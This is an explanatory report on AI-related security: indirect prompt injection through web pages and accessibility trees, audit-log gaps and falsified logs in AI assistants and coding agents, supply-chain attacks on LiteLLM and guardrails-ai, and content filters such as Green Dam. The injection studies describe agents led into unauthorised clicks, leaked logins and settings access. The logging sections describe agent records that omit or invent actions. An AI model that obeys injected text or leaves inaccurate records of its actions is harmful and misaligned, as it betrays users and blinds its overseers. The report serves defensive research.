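This would have stopped the Browsealoud attack if the intruders could change the file but not sign it. Nobody has said publicly how they got in, so it is impossible to tell whether they could have signed it. According to the draft, a stolen key defeats the check, and replacing a key is difficult because every customer has to edit its pages. A signature also proves only where a script came from, so a dishonest supplier could sign a planted function. Chrome and Edge have supported the method since autumn 2025, but WebDX's *Signature-based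 resource integrity* listed no support in Firefox or Safari in early 2026.

For a small public body, the simplest option may be to host its own copy of an approved version (version pinning) and test each update before switching to it. That brings back some of the work the body was trying to avoid, but the read-aloud button keeps working.

### The accessibility tree

Screen readers work from an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page or app supplied by the browser or phone, rather than from the image on the screen. Each entry gives an item's type (such as button, heading or checkbox), its name, and its state, such as ticked or unticked. The entries follow the layout of the page, so a blind person can jump from heading to heading.

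Some of this text is never visible. A search button may show only a magnifying glass while the accessibility tree contains the word "Search", and a photograph's description is written for people who cannot see the image. WCAG requires both, so many websites must include this hidden text by law.

AI agents that browse the web or operate a phone now read the same accessibility tree, which takes less compute and is more reliable than working from screenshots alone. Security researchers worry about indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows a stranger's text as if it were an instruction from the user. A person watching the screen may not see all the text the agent reads.

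### Two studies of misled agents

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested a web agent that ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They gave the agent 200 different tasks on pages from each of five real websites. Misleading text in the page made the agent take an action the researchers had chosen, such as clicking an advertisement, at least 83 percent of the time on every site.

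They also tried to make the agent reveal login details on copies of 11 login pages they had not used while preparing the attack. The agent revealed the username or the password on six, and both on three. It resisted best when the user's request had one obvious answer, such as clicking a particular logo.

The same misleading text failed on two other small models. The study therefore shows that one weak model was easy to mislead, but it provides little evidence about the much stronger models people use as agents in late 2026.

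For *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) ran 420 trials on real Android phones. They tested two programs that operate the phones, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two newer models that anyone can download. In most trials, the agent had an ordinary task, such as summarising a note, and the misleading text was meant to make it open the phone's settings and report a harmless technical detail.

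| Program and model | Text influenced the agent's plan | Agent took an unauthorised step | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 35B | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 35B | 33% | 28% | 15% |

These are averages over the kinds of attack. MobileRun's averages include one kind that does not apply to Mobile-Use. Without it, MobileRun's success rates drop to 80 and 49 percent, and the gap between the two programs is small with Gemma but still large with Qwen. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran each combination only five times, so a single trial could move a result by 20 percentage points.

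Neither study reports a real attack. They found an exploitable flaw in the agents. The accessibility tree worked as intended when it passed on the text it contained, and no law requires an agent to obey that text.

### Protecting agents without shutting out disabled users

One possible response is to restrict what goes into the accessibility tree or who may read it. Google tried something similar in November 2017, when it told developers to stop using Android's accessibility services for anything except helping disabled people, or have their apps removed from its app store. Password managers and automation apps, which disabled people also use, depended on the same services. Google suspended the plan a month later after developers objected.

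Restricting the accessibility tree would not solve the problem, because most of the misleading text in the Android study was in ordinary content that a person could have read on the screen. Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the tree had mixed effects. With Gemma, the success rate rose from 85 to 90 percent in one mode and fell from 89 to 62 percent in another.

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose defences that change the agent and leave the accessibility tree as it is. Nobody has yet tested these defences on the full set of attacks. The agent would keep track of which app each piece of text came from and whether the user could see it. It could summarise that text but not follow instructions in it. Before doing something unrelated to the task, such as opening the settings while summarising a note, it would have to check a rule or ask the user.

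Johnson and colleagues suggest cleaning the text before the model reads it and wording the agent's standing instructions to be harder to override. If the cleaning applies only to the agent's copy, screen readers still receive the full text.

Deivasigamani and colleagues also suggest comparing the tree with a screenshot to find text that is not visible. The comparison would flag legitimate hidden text too, including the "Search" label and every picture description. An agent that discarded all of this text would understand well-made accessible pages less well and give blind users worse help. It can avoid this by using hidden text as information without following any instructions in it. Because a blind user can't glance at the screen to see what the agent is about to do, requests for confirmation have to describe the action in words that a screen reader can speak.

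## Activity logs as entry point, data store and incomplete record

When an AI agent does something its user never asked for, the audit log may be the only way to find out what happened. Lawmakers therefore want AI systems to keep logs, but logging creates its own risks. The code that writes a log handles text from strangers, and the log can collect secrets or miss the event an investigator needs.

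### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their purpose, such as screening job applicants or pricing health insurance. Others are part of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A chatbot that only tells an insurance customer why a claim is late would probably fall into neither group.

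*Article 12*, reproduced in full by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, notice major changes to the system and monitor it in use. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Makers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant.

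According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers of these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The privacy association IAPP describes a matching duty for organisations that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, which worried companies because they lacked standards and technical guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market before the duties apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

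Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reports that in September an international standard for AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Zhao also objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email". A company could therefore have the required log and still be unable to prove what it tells its customers.

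### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to write logs. In July 2013 a contributor proposed a feature that let it look up data through JNDI, a standard way for Java programs to fetch information from other systems. The project's volunteer maintainers reviewed the code and accepted it a day later.

The feature had a flaw, now called Log4Shell. Log4j carried out lookups even when the instruction to do so appeared inside a message it was recording. Programs constantly log text from strangers, such as a mistyped username, so an attacker who got the right text into a log could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The US government's vulnerability database listed the flaw at 10.0, the highest severity score.

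The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, reconstructs how the Log4j flaw became public.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 29 November | Apache starts discussing a repair in public, as the project does with all its code |
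| 1 December | A technology company sees the earliest known use of the flaw, probably someone testing the engineer's demonstration |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw, and reports of attacks follow |
| 10 December | Apache releases a repaired version earlier than planned |
| 14 to 28 December | Apache repairs three related flaws in further releases |

Owners had trouble finding Log4j in their systems. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, which other developers had built into products, so a company could depend on Log4j without having chosen it. Common scanning methods often missed these copies, and Apache had no list of users to warn. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. Even owners who found a copy might have to wait for a supplier's update. While they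 waited, some deleted the vulnerable file, blocked outgoing connections or unplugged the machine.

By July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell. Attackers seemed to have used the vulnerability less than many experts had predicted, but nobody was reliably measuring how much they used it. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

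Companies used Log4j by custom. Some were legally required to keep logs, but no law required this package, and a program can keep a log without looking up data on other people's servers. The project did review the change, so the case also doesn't show that logging code gets less attention than other code. The board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have caught the flaw, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. That fits the experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which most reviewers missed a security flaw until someone asked them to look for security problems.

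### DeepSeek's exposed chat records

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table contained more than a million log entries, the oldest dated 6 January. The entries included users' plain-text chat messages and secret keys that programs use to prove their identity.

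DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz announced the exposure on 29 January, according to *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025). Nobody has publicly established whether anyone else copied the data before DeepSeek closed the database. The million log entries may represent fewer than a million conversations, because many may have recorded internal operations.

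This was a simple, exploitable flaw that a password would have prevented. Chinese law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but there is no public evidence that it required DeepSeek to store chats and keys in this form. The stored data look like ordinary operational records that the company kept routinely.

Wiz says the open database allowed full control over its contents. A stranger could have changed or deleted entries as well as read them, which would have made the log unreliable as evidence.

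### Files that Microsoft 365 Copilot read without a record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log is supposed to record which file. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, technical chief of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that this record was sometimes missing.

In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that the audit log had no record of the access when Copilot summarised a file without linking to it. Users could ask for such a summary, but it could also happen by chance, and Korman came across it while testing a product. Copilot works with the user's permissions, so the flaw did not give users access to any new files, but it meant that an employee about to join a competitor could read confidential documents without the log recording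 it.

Korman reported the problem immediately. Microsoft started trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behavior had changed. On 2 August Microsoft said that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish on 18 August.

On a call on 14 August, Microsoft confirmed that it did not plan to tell customers. It also declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier used to track a security flaw. It first said that it issues these numbers when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach everyone automatically. But according to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers did not need to act. Microsoft then said that it had rated this flaw "important", which is below "critical". Korman accepts that this follows the company's policy but thinks the policy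 is wrong. Microsoft's reasoning is public only through Korman's account of the exchange.

Korman's argument for telling customers is the stronger one. An automatic repair makes future log entries complete but doesn't correct past ones. A hospital that had used the log to check who opened a patient's file would need to know that its answer might be wrong. US health privacy law (HIPAA) requires hospitals to track access to patient data, while many other companies keep the log by custom.

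Michael Bargury, technical chief of the security company Zenity, had described the gap before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so it lasted at least a year. The heise headline's claim that Copilot "falsified" logs is too strong, since the known problem was missing information and nobody has shown that it was deliberate. On the public evidence, it was an exploitable flaw. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records no specific harm, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a customer would normally use the audit log to discover harm.

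### Changes that Copilot Studio did not log

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own AI agents. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) reports that the security company Datadog found four kinds of administrative change that the service failed to log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These were changing how users log in to an agent, changing whether it records conversations, sharing it with colleagues, and publishing a new version.

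Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off its conversation records without either change appearing in the audit log. Knowles does not report that anyone did this. As with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the evidence points to an exploitable flaw in a log that only some customers are legally required to keep.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog notices the missing entries |
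| 2 September | Datadog reports them to Microsoft |
| 23 September | Microsoft rates the problem "important" |
| By 5 October | Microsoft repairs the logging of all four changes |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
| 16 December | Microsoft says another repair is in development |
| 16 January 2026 | One of the two now appears some of the time |
| 2 March | Microsoft says its engineers cannot reproduce the problem |

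The two changes that went missing again, to logins and conversation records, are the ones an intruder would most want to hide. Datadog still saw the problem when Knowles published the findings on 10 March. Its test setup may have differed from Microsoft's in a way neither company noticed. Microsoft said a fifth type of event was working as intended and corrected its documentation, but Knowles doesn't mention any notice to customers about the gaps.

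Korman and Datadog both found gaps in the logs by performing an action and then checking whether it had been recorded. Any customer can run the same test, though it covers only the actions they think to try. They would also need to repeat it, since Copilot Studio passed in October and failed in November.

### How a log can reveal later changes

A common way to protect a log is to link its entries with fingerprints, the short codes that browsers can also use to check scripts. Let eᵢ be entry number i, H the method of calculating a fingerprint, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of text. The fingerprint stored with each entry is

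hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and on the fingerprint before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, h₀. Programmers call the result a hash chain. Here is a log with three entries and invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer):

| i | Entry eᵢ | Calculation | Stored fingerprint hᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
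| 1 | 09:00 Kim opens the lunch menu | H(h₀ ‖ e₁) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05 Kim opens the payroll file | H(7c1e ‖ e₂) | 40fa |
| 3 | 09:10 Kim logs out | H(40fa ‖ e₃) | b92d |

Suppose Kim later changes the second entry to "Kim opens the holiday calendar". An auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets d386 instead of 40fa and knows that something has changed. If Kim also replaces 40fa with d386, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because H(d386 ‖ e₃) gives 15c7 and the log still contains b92d.

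Kim can replace that one too, making the chain consistent again. The only remaining evidence would be an earlier copy of b92d, so someone outside Kim's control has to keep the latest fingerprint. That person could also use it to detect whether Kim has deleted the last entry, which the chain alone wouldn't show because the first two entries would still match each other.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software for AI agents that uses such a chain. The software keeps the number of entries and the latest fingerprint in a separate file, so deleting entries from the end of the log leaves a mismatch. But the file is on the same machine as the log, so an intruder who controls the machine could change both. The paper says the file is no substitute for a copy held elsewhere.

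### Why the chain would not have revealed the Copilot gap

Suppose Copilot reads the payroll file for Kim at 09:05 and doesn't log it. The log goes straight from the lunch menu entry to the logout entry. The second fingerprint is now H(7c1e ‖ e₃), which is correct for the entries that exist. Any copy kept outside the company will also match, because the payroll read was never included in the calculation.

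Numbering the entries or linking them in a hash chain would not have revealed the Copilot gap, because both methods cover only the events that the software writes down. If someone opens the payroll file and the software doesn't record it, the log is the same as on a day when nobody opened the file, so examining the log cannot distinguish the two days. Zhao proves more generally that if two possible histories produce the same records, those records cannot settle a claim that is true in one history and false in the other.

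Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem using Aider, a program that lets AI models write code. They added a hash chain to Aider's log and then made Aider record 28 sessions wrongly. The chain passed its check every time, even though 14 of the records left out the model's reply and the other 14 included a sentence the model had never written.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, another coding program, accepts only one action at a time. If a model's reply contained several, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It discarded replies in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 test sessions, but the logs still looked orderly.

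### A second record

The remedy is to have the storage system write the record instead of the assistant. Copilot cannot read a payroll file unless some system supplies its contents, and that system can log the file, the time and the user Copilot was acting for. If the assistant answers from a search index that already contains a copy of the text, the index has to keep the record.

The assistant's own log is still useful for comparison with the storage system's log. If an access appears only in the storage system's log, the assistant failed to log it, as happened with Copilot. If an access appears only in the assistant's log, either the entry is invented or the assistant can reach files by a route the storage system does not record. The comparison cannot reveal an access missing from both logs.

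Dai and colleagues kept a second record of the messages between the coding programs and the AI models, and of the processes that ran on the computer. Comparing the logs with this record exposed all 28 false logs from Aider. They also tested whether people and AI models could spot careful changes by reading a log without a second record.

| Method | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
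|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Comparison with a second record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The comparison and the readers were tested on different sessions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference in their results. The comparison flagged no unaltered logs, but only after Dai and colleagues had adjusted its rules. In an earlier test, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how the programs end a session. The adjustment reduced that number to one. A company that skipped this work might get so many false alarms that its staff stopped reading them.

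The second record has to be made where the action takes effect. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of messages contained the false pass, but the record of processes showed that the test had failed.

Comparing records can also be inconclusive. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's log shows three emails and the company's mail server shows four. Either the log is incomplete or someone else sent the fourth email. The server's records would show which if the agent had its own account, but it shares one with a person.

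Who controls the second record matters too. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the storage behind it, so comparing the two records would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest supplier could falsify both. A customer whose AI traffic passes through a gateway such as LiteLLM could keep its own, more independent record there. Independent records are still rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs for running AI agents and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the program.

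### Keeping more for oversight and less for privacy

A second record also gives thieves a second collection of data to steal, and DeepSeek's exposed database is an example of that risk. Dai and colleagues had to keep copies of complete messages to check the programs' logs, and their outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as those logs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs should also show how people and the AI system divided the work. It says records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for Article 12, because many failures arise from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. These logs would help investigators but would also record a good deal about how employees do their jobs.

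The GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to erasure and requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. But the 2026 amendments also let the European Union's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data the Office needs to check their compliance. A company could therefore have to delete some data and preserve other data from the same log.

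The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because different questions need different records. The user's name, the file and the time would have been enough to expose the Copilot gap, with no text from the document or the conversation. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check a particular claim, and limiting who can read them and for how long. But some investigations need the content too. An investigator needs the conversation to find out why a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, and Article 12 requires facial recognition logs to include the input that produced a match.

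*Mandato* (2026), which describes a system that checks and logs an agent's actions before they take effect, suggests storing fingerprints of some details instead of the details themselves. An auditor who already has a document can then confirm that it was the one an agent sent, while someone who steals the log cannot read the fingerprinted details. This works badly for details that are easy to guess, because a thief with a list of employees' email addresses could calculate each address's fingerprint and look for matches, unless the calculation also includes a secret key.

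Fingerprints can also let a company use a hash chain and still honor the right to erasure. If the chain contains a customer's message, deleting the message breaks every later check. The company can instead store the message separately and put only its fingerprint, calculated with a random key, into the chain. When the customer asks for deletion, the company erases the message and the key. The log still shows that a message arrived and when, but no longer shows its content.

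## Attacks on packages that filter and route AI traffic

The software that filters and forwards messages to an AI model handles the same text that ends up in the logs, and it often has access to valuable keys. In 2026 attackers tampered with two widely used products of this kind, guardrails-ai once and LiteLLM twice. All three cases involved hijacked components. Companies had adopted both products by custom, since rules that require content filters or usage records do not specify which package to use.

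### What these packages can reach

A guardrail package filters a model's inputs and outputs, like the filters in the insurance chatbot, using rules the developer chooses. One rule might block any answer that promises a payout. The free Python package guardrails-ai adds checks like these and can also make the model's answers follow a fixed format, such as a claim number and a date.

A package that filters AI traffic needs only the text it checks. But a Python package runs with the same access as the program that loads it, so it can usually read that program's passwords and the secret keys the program uses to identify itself to AI providers. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* identifies this proximity to keys and cloud credentials as the main danger when someone tampers with such a package.

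A gateway such as LiteLLM holds even more in one place, because it can also store a company's keys for every AI provider the company uses. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard*, a study for the security company Wiz, that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

A gateway can improve security because each application needs only a limited key to the gateway, so the company doesn't have to copy its provider keys into dozens of programs. But a single break-in at the gateway can expose all the provider keys, along with every question and answer that passes through it.

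### LiteLLM in March 2026

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages searched the computers they were installed on for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM suspected that the attackers got in through Trivy, a free security scanner it ran during automated builds, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms this. The internet company Akamai traces the attack to a misconfigured automated task in Trivy's project, which a group called TeamPCP exploited to steal an access token. About three weeks later, on 19 March, the group reportedly used the token to compromise the scanner. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that this gave TeamPCP a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI credentials.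 The group could then upload its own versions to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

A scanner only needs to read code, so under least privilege it would have run without access to the publishing credentials. Comparing the PyPI files with the source code would also have revealed the tampering, because the malicious code was only in the PyPI files. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its earlier releases and found them clean.

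A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that the bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon used Claude to confirm the attack and then reported it to PyPI, according to Willison (2026). PyPI received 13 reports in all.

Accounts of the scale differ. Willison also cites a count by Daniel Hnyk, who used PyPI's public download data.

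| Source | Time the versions were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| Hnyk, cited by Willison | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | No figure |

PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI runs the registry and gives separate times for the first report and the quarantine. The two download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Hnyk's count works out to about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's to about 780.

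PyPI used its count to estimate the share of installations that automatically take the newest version. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. That is roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, and 119,000 of them, or 46 percent, fetched a tampered version. PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50 percent. Hnyk found that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88 percent of them accepted the tampered versions, so some victims may have installed LiteLLM only because another package required it.

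Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's automated builds can fetch a package hundreds of times a day. Ofonagoro (2026) reports that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although the article's headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, states the exposure as fact.

### guardrails-ai in May 2026

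The guardrails-ai attack also started with a stolen credential. According to the maintainers' findings, as reported by Gurucul, someone stole an employee's GitHub access token. The attacker used it to start automated tasks in several of the project's code repositories, which exposed the credentials for publishing to PyPI. The attacker then published version 0.10.1.

Gurucul compared this version with the previous one and found about 15 added lines in a single file, so a developer who made the same comparison before updating would have had very little to read. On Linux machines, the added lines downloaded and ran another program whenever an application loaded the package.

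OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the maintainers' advisory in a public vulnerability database, says the release appeared at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The advisory warns anyone who installed the version "on May 11", but 6 pm in California was already 1 am on 12 May in UTC, which many servers use for their logs. A European company that searched its records for 11 May could have wrongly concluded it was safe.

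The maintainers saw no requests to their servers from the malicious version and found no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems. But the added code contacted a server that did not belong to the project, so data stolen from a user's machine could have gone straight to the attackers without appearing in those logs. The maintainers told users to treat affected machines as potentially compromised and replace every credential on them. They also cancelled all keys to two of their own services on 13 May.

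The release was part of a larger attack. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes it to TeamPCP and to a worm, or self-spreading malware, called Mini Shai-Hulud. The worm steals credentials and adds itself to every package they give access to, so each infected developer can infect the users of several more packages. LiteLLM, which was not affected, cites a count of more than 170 compromised packages on npm (the JavaScript registry) and two on PyPI. One of the two PyPI packages was for using Mistral's AI models.

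### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks. It also switched to short-lived credentials for publishing, started paying outsiders who reported flaws, and hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway. On 21 October, in the company's words, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have warned anyone.

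Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's final account.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal tool. It removes the file but doesn't cancel the key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and steals a GitHub token |
| 21 October, about 11:40 | The malicious version appears on PyPI and in collections of ready-to-run copies |
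| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the ready-to-run copies |

This account replaces the company's initial belief that the attacker had found the token in the logs of an internal gateway. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary, repeats that earlier explanation.

The internal tool was an experimental platform where AI agents proposed code changes. It needed permission to submit proposals, but the token stored in it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. The attacker used that token to obtain tokens belonging to two engineers and keys to several internal systems.

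The attacker first tried to publish the malicious version by making the release process fetch its code from a different repository. That change required approval from a restricted group, but the attacker could not get that approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

A release normally also needs approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

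LiteLLM said in its first report that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". These controls were not really independent, because the owner's token could override them. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the office-device rule even if it had still been in force. They think the attacker used separate identities to make the audit logs look less suspicious. Approval from a second account was worthless because one person controlled both accounts, as with the rogue maintainer Imtiaz and Williams had warned about.

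#### What the malware did

Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes malware that stole credentials and could load further code. Drawing on that analysis, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malware was designed to run whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that it took the AI providers' keys from the LiteLLM gateway's database. LiteLLM advised users to replace every password and key an infected machine could reach, because removing the package would not make a stolen key safe again.

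Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. That is about 470 a minute on PyPI, well below the rate in March. One guess is that users have become more careful about automatic updates, but the rates are hard to compare because the two attacks happened at different times of day and different organisations counted the downloads. A company that waited even one day before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks and the guardrails-ai release.

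Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this matched a known type of crime in which thieves run AI services on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. When Martin's report appeared on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Flaws in the filters themselves

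Both products also had exploitable flaws in the features that perform or support safety checks. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own filters as small programs that the gateway runs. Shriki found that someone with administrator access could use this feature to take full control of the server. Of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, 9.6 percent (about 295) accepted a publicly known default key or required no key, so a stranger could have taken control of those servers too. LiteLLM has since fixed the flaw.

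In March, LiteLLM had reported another problem with custom filters. If a filter returned the whole request after checking it, the gateway could write the user's secret keys to its logs in plain text. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have used the keys.

guardrails-ai had a flaw in how it installed ready-made checks from its public collection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) explains that someone who published a malicious check there could run code on the computer of anyone who installed it. The attackers in May did not need this flaw, because they had the project's publishing credentials.

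These flaws show that a safety filter can itself be unsafe, but they do not show that developers review filters less carefully than other code. In 2026 researchers also found serious flaws in LiteLLM's code for logins, key checks and connections to outside tools. Attackers exploited the key-checking flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. The number of flaws found in a feature also depends on how hard researchers looked. Shriki examined custom filters because they run user-supplied code, which is a good reason to examine any feature.

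### Whether the safety role mattered

The attackers' behaviour suggests they wanted credentials and access to more victims. In October the attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models, and later tried to find models the stolen Amazon accounts could use. PyPI describes the March attack as part of a cycle in which credentials stolen from one project's users let attackers tamper with the next project.

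TeamPCP's other targets also fit this explanation. Datadog Security Labs reports that the March campaign passed through Trivy, npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days later it hit Telnyx, a package for phone services that is unrelated to AI safety. The guardrails-ai worm spread wherever its stolen credentials worked, so the attackers may not have chosen that package deliberately.

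The attack on Trivy comes closest to using safety software as cover. Companies run security scanners for protection, and LiteLLM ran Trivy where it could reach LiteLLM's publishing credentials. But that access alone would have been reason enough to attack Trivy, and there is no public evidence that a law or customer required LiteLLM to use it, or that TeamPCP expected people to inspect a scanner less carefully.

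There is also no public evidence that reviewers neglected any of these packages because of their safety role. In March the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's reviewers never saw them. In May the attacker also published with stolen credentials, and the public accounts do not mention anyone approving the added lines. In October the approval rule worked until the attacker disabled it.

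The attackers' motives are not fully known. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but the charges do not establish why the group picked each target. A product's safety role may still have mattered indirectly, because software that filters or forwards every message is likely to have access to valuable keys. This supports the concern about wide access, but an ordinary package with the same access would have been just as useful to these attackers.

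## Content filters and moderation in deployed AI

Anyone can read the code of guardrails-ai, but many content filters work by secret rules, sometimes for good reason. A published list of banned phrases would help people get around the filter, and nobody can lawfully publish a collection of illegal images. People who can't see the rules, though, can judge a filter only by what it blocks, and they may not notice if it does something else as well.

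### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009 the Chinese government notified computer makers that every new PC sold in the country after 1 July must include a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. Officials presented it as a way to protect children from pornography. The OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* notes that the supplier, Jinhui, reportedly had little or no experience with software for so many users.

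Green Dam compared web addresses with lists of banned sites and looked for pictures with large areas of skin colour. It also monitored what people typed in other programs and closed any program in which it found a banned phrase. In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) report the results of less than 12 hours of testing. They could read the phrase lists because Jinhui had scrambled them without using a secret key. The lists contained obscenities but also political phrases, including references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Some of the website lists came from CyberSitter, an American filtering program. A CyberSitter news bulletin from 2004 came with them, probably by accident.

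The researchers also found two serious flaws in Green Dam. It handled web addresses unsafely, so any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Its filter updates had a similar weakness and travelled over an unencrypted connection. Jinhui, or someone impersonating its update server, could have used the updates to install malicious software.

Jinhui released a repaired version on 13 June, two days after the researchers' report, but kept the old version number and did not announce the change. Only people who downloaded the program again got the repair, because Jinhui did not send it through Green Dam's own update system. Wolchok and colleagues found another flaw with the same effect in little more than an hour.

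The CECC, a US government commission on China, cited a finding that the scope of Green Dam's filter could change without notice to the user. One update in June removed 603 entries from the list of sites that the filter never blocked.
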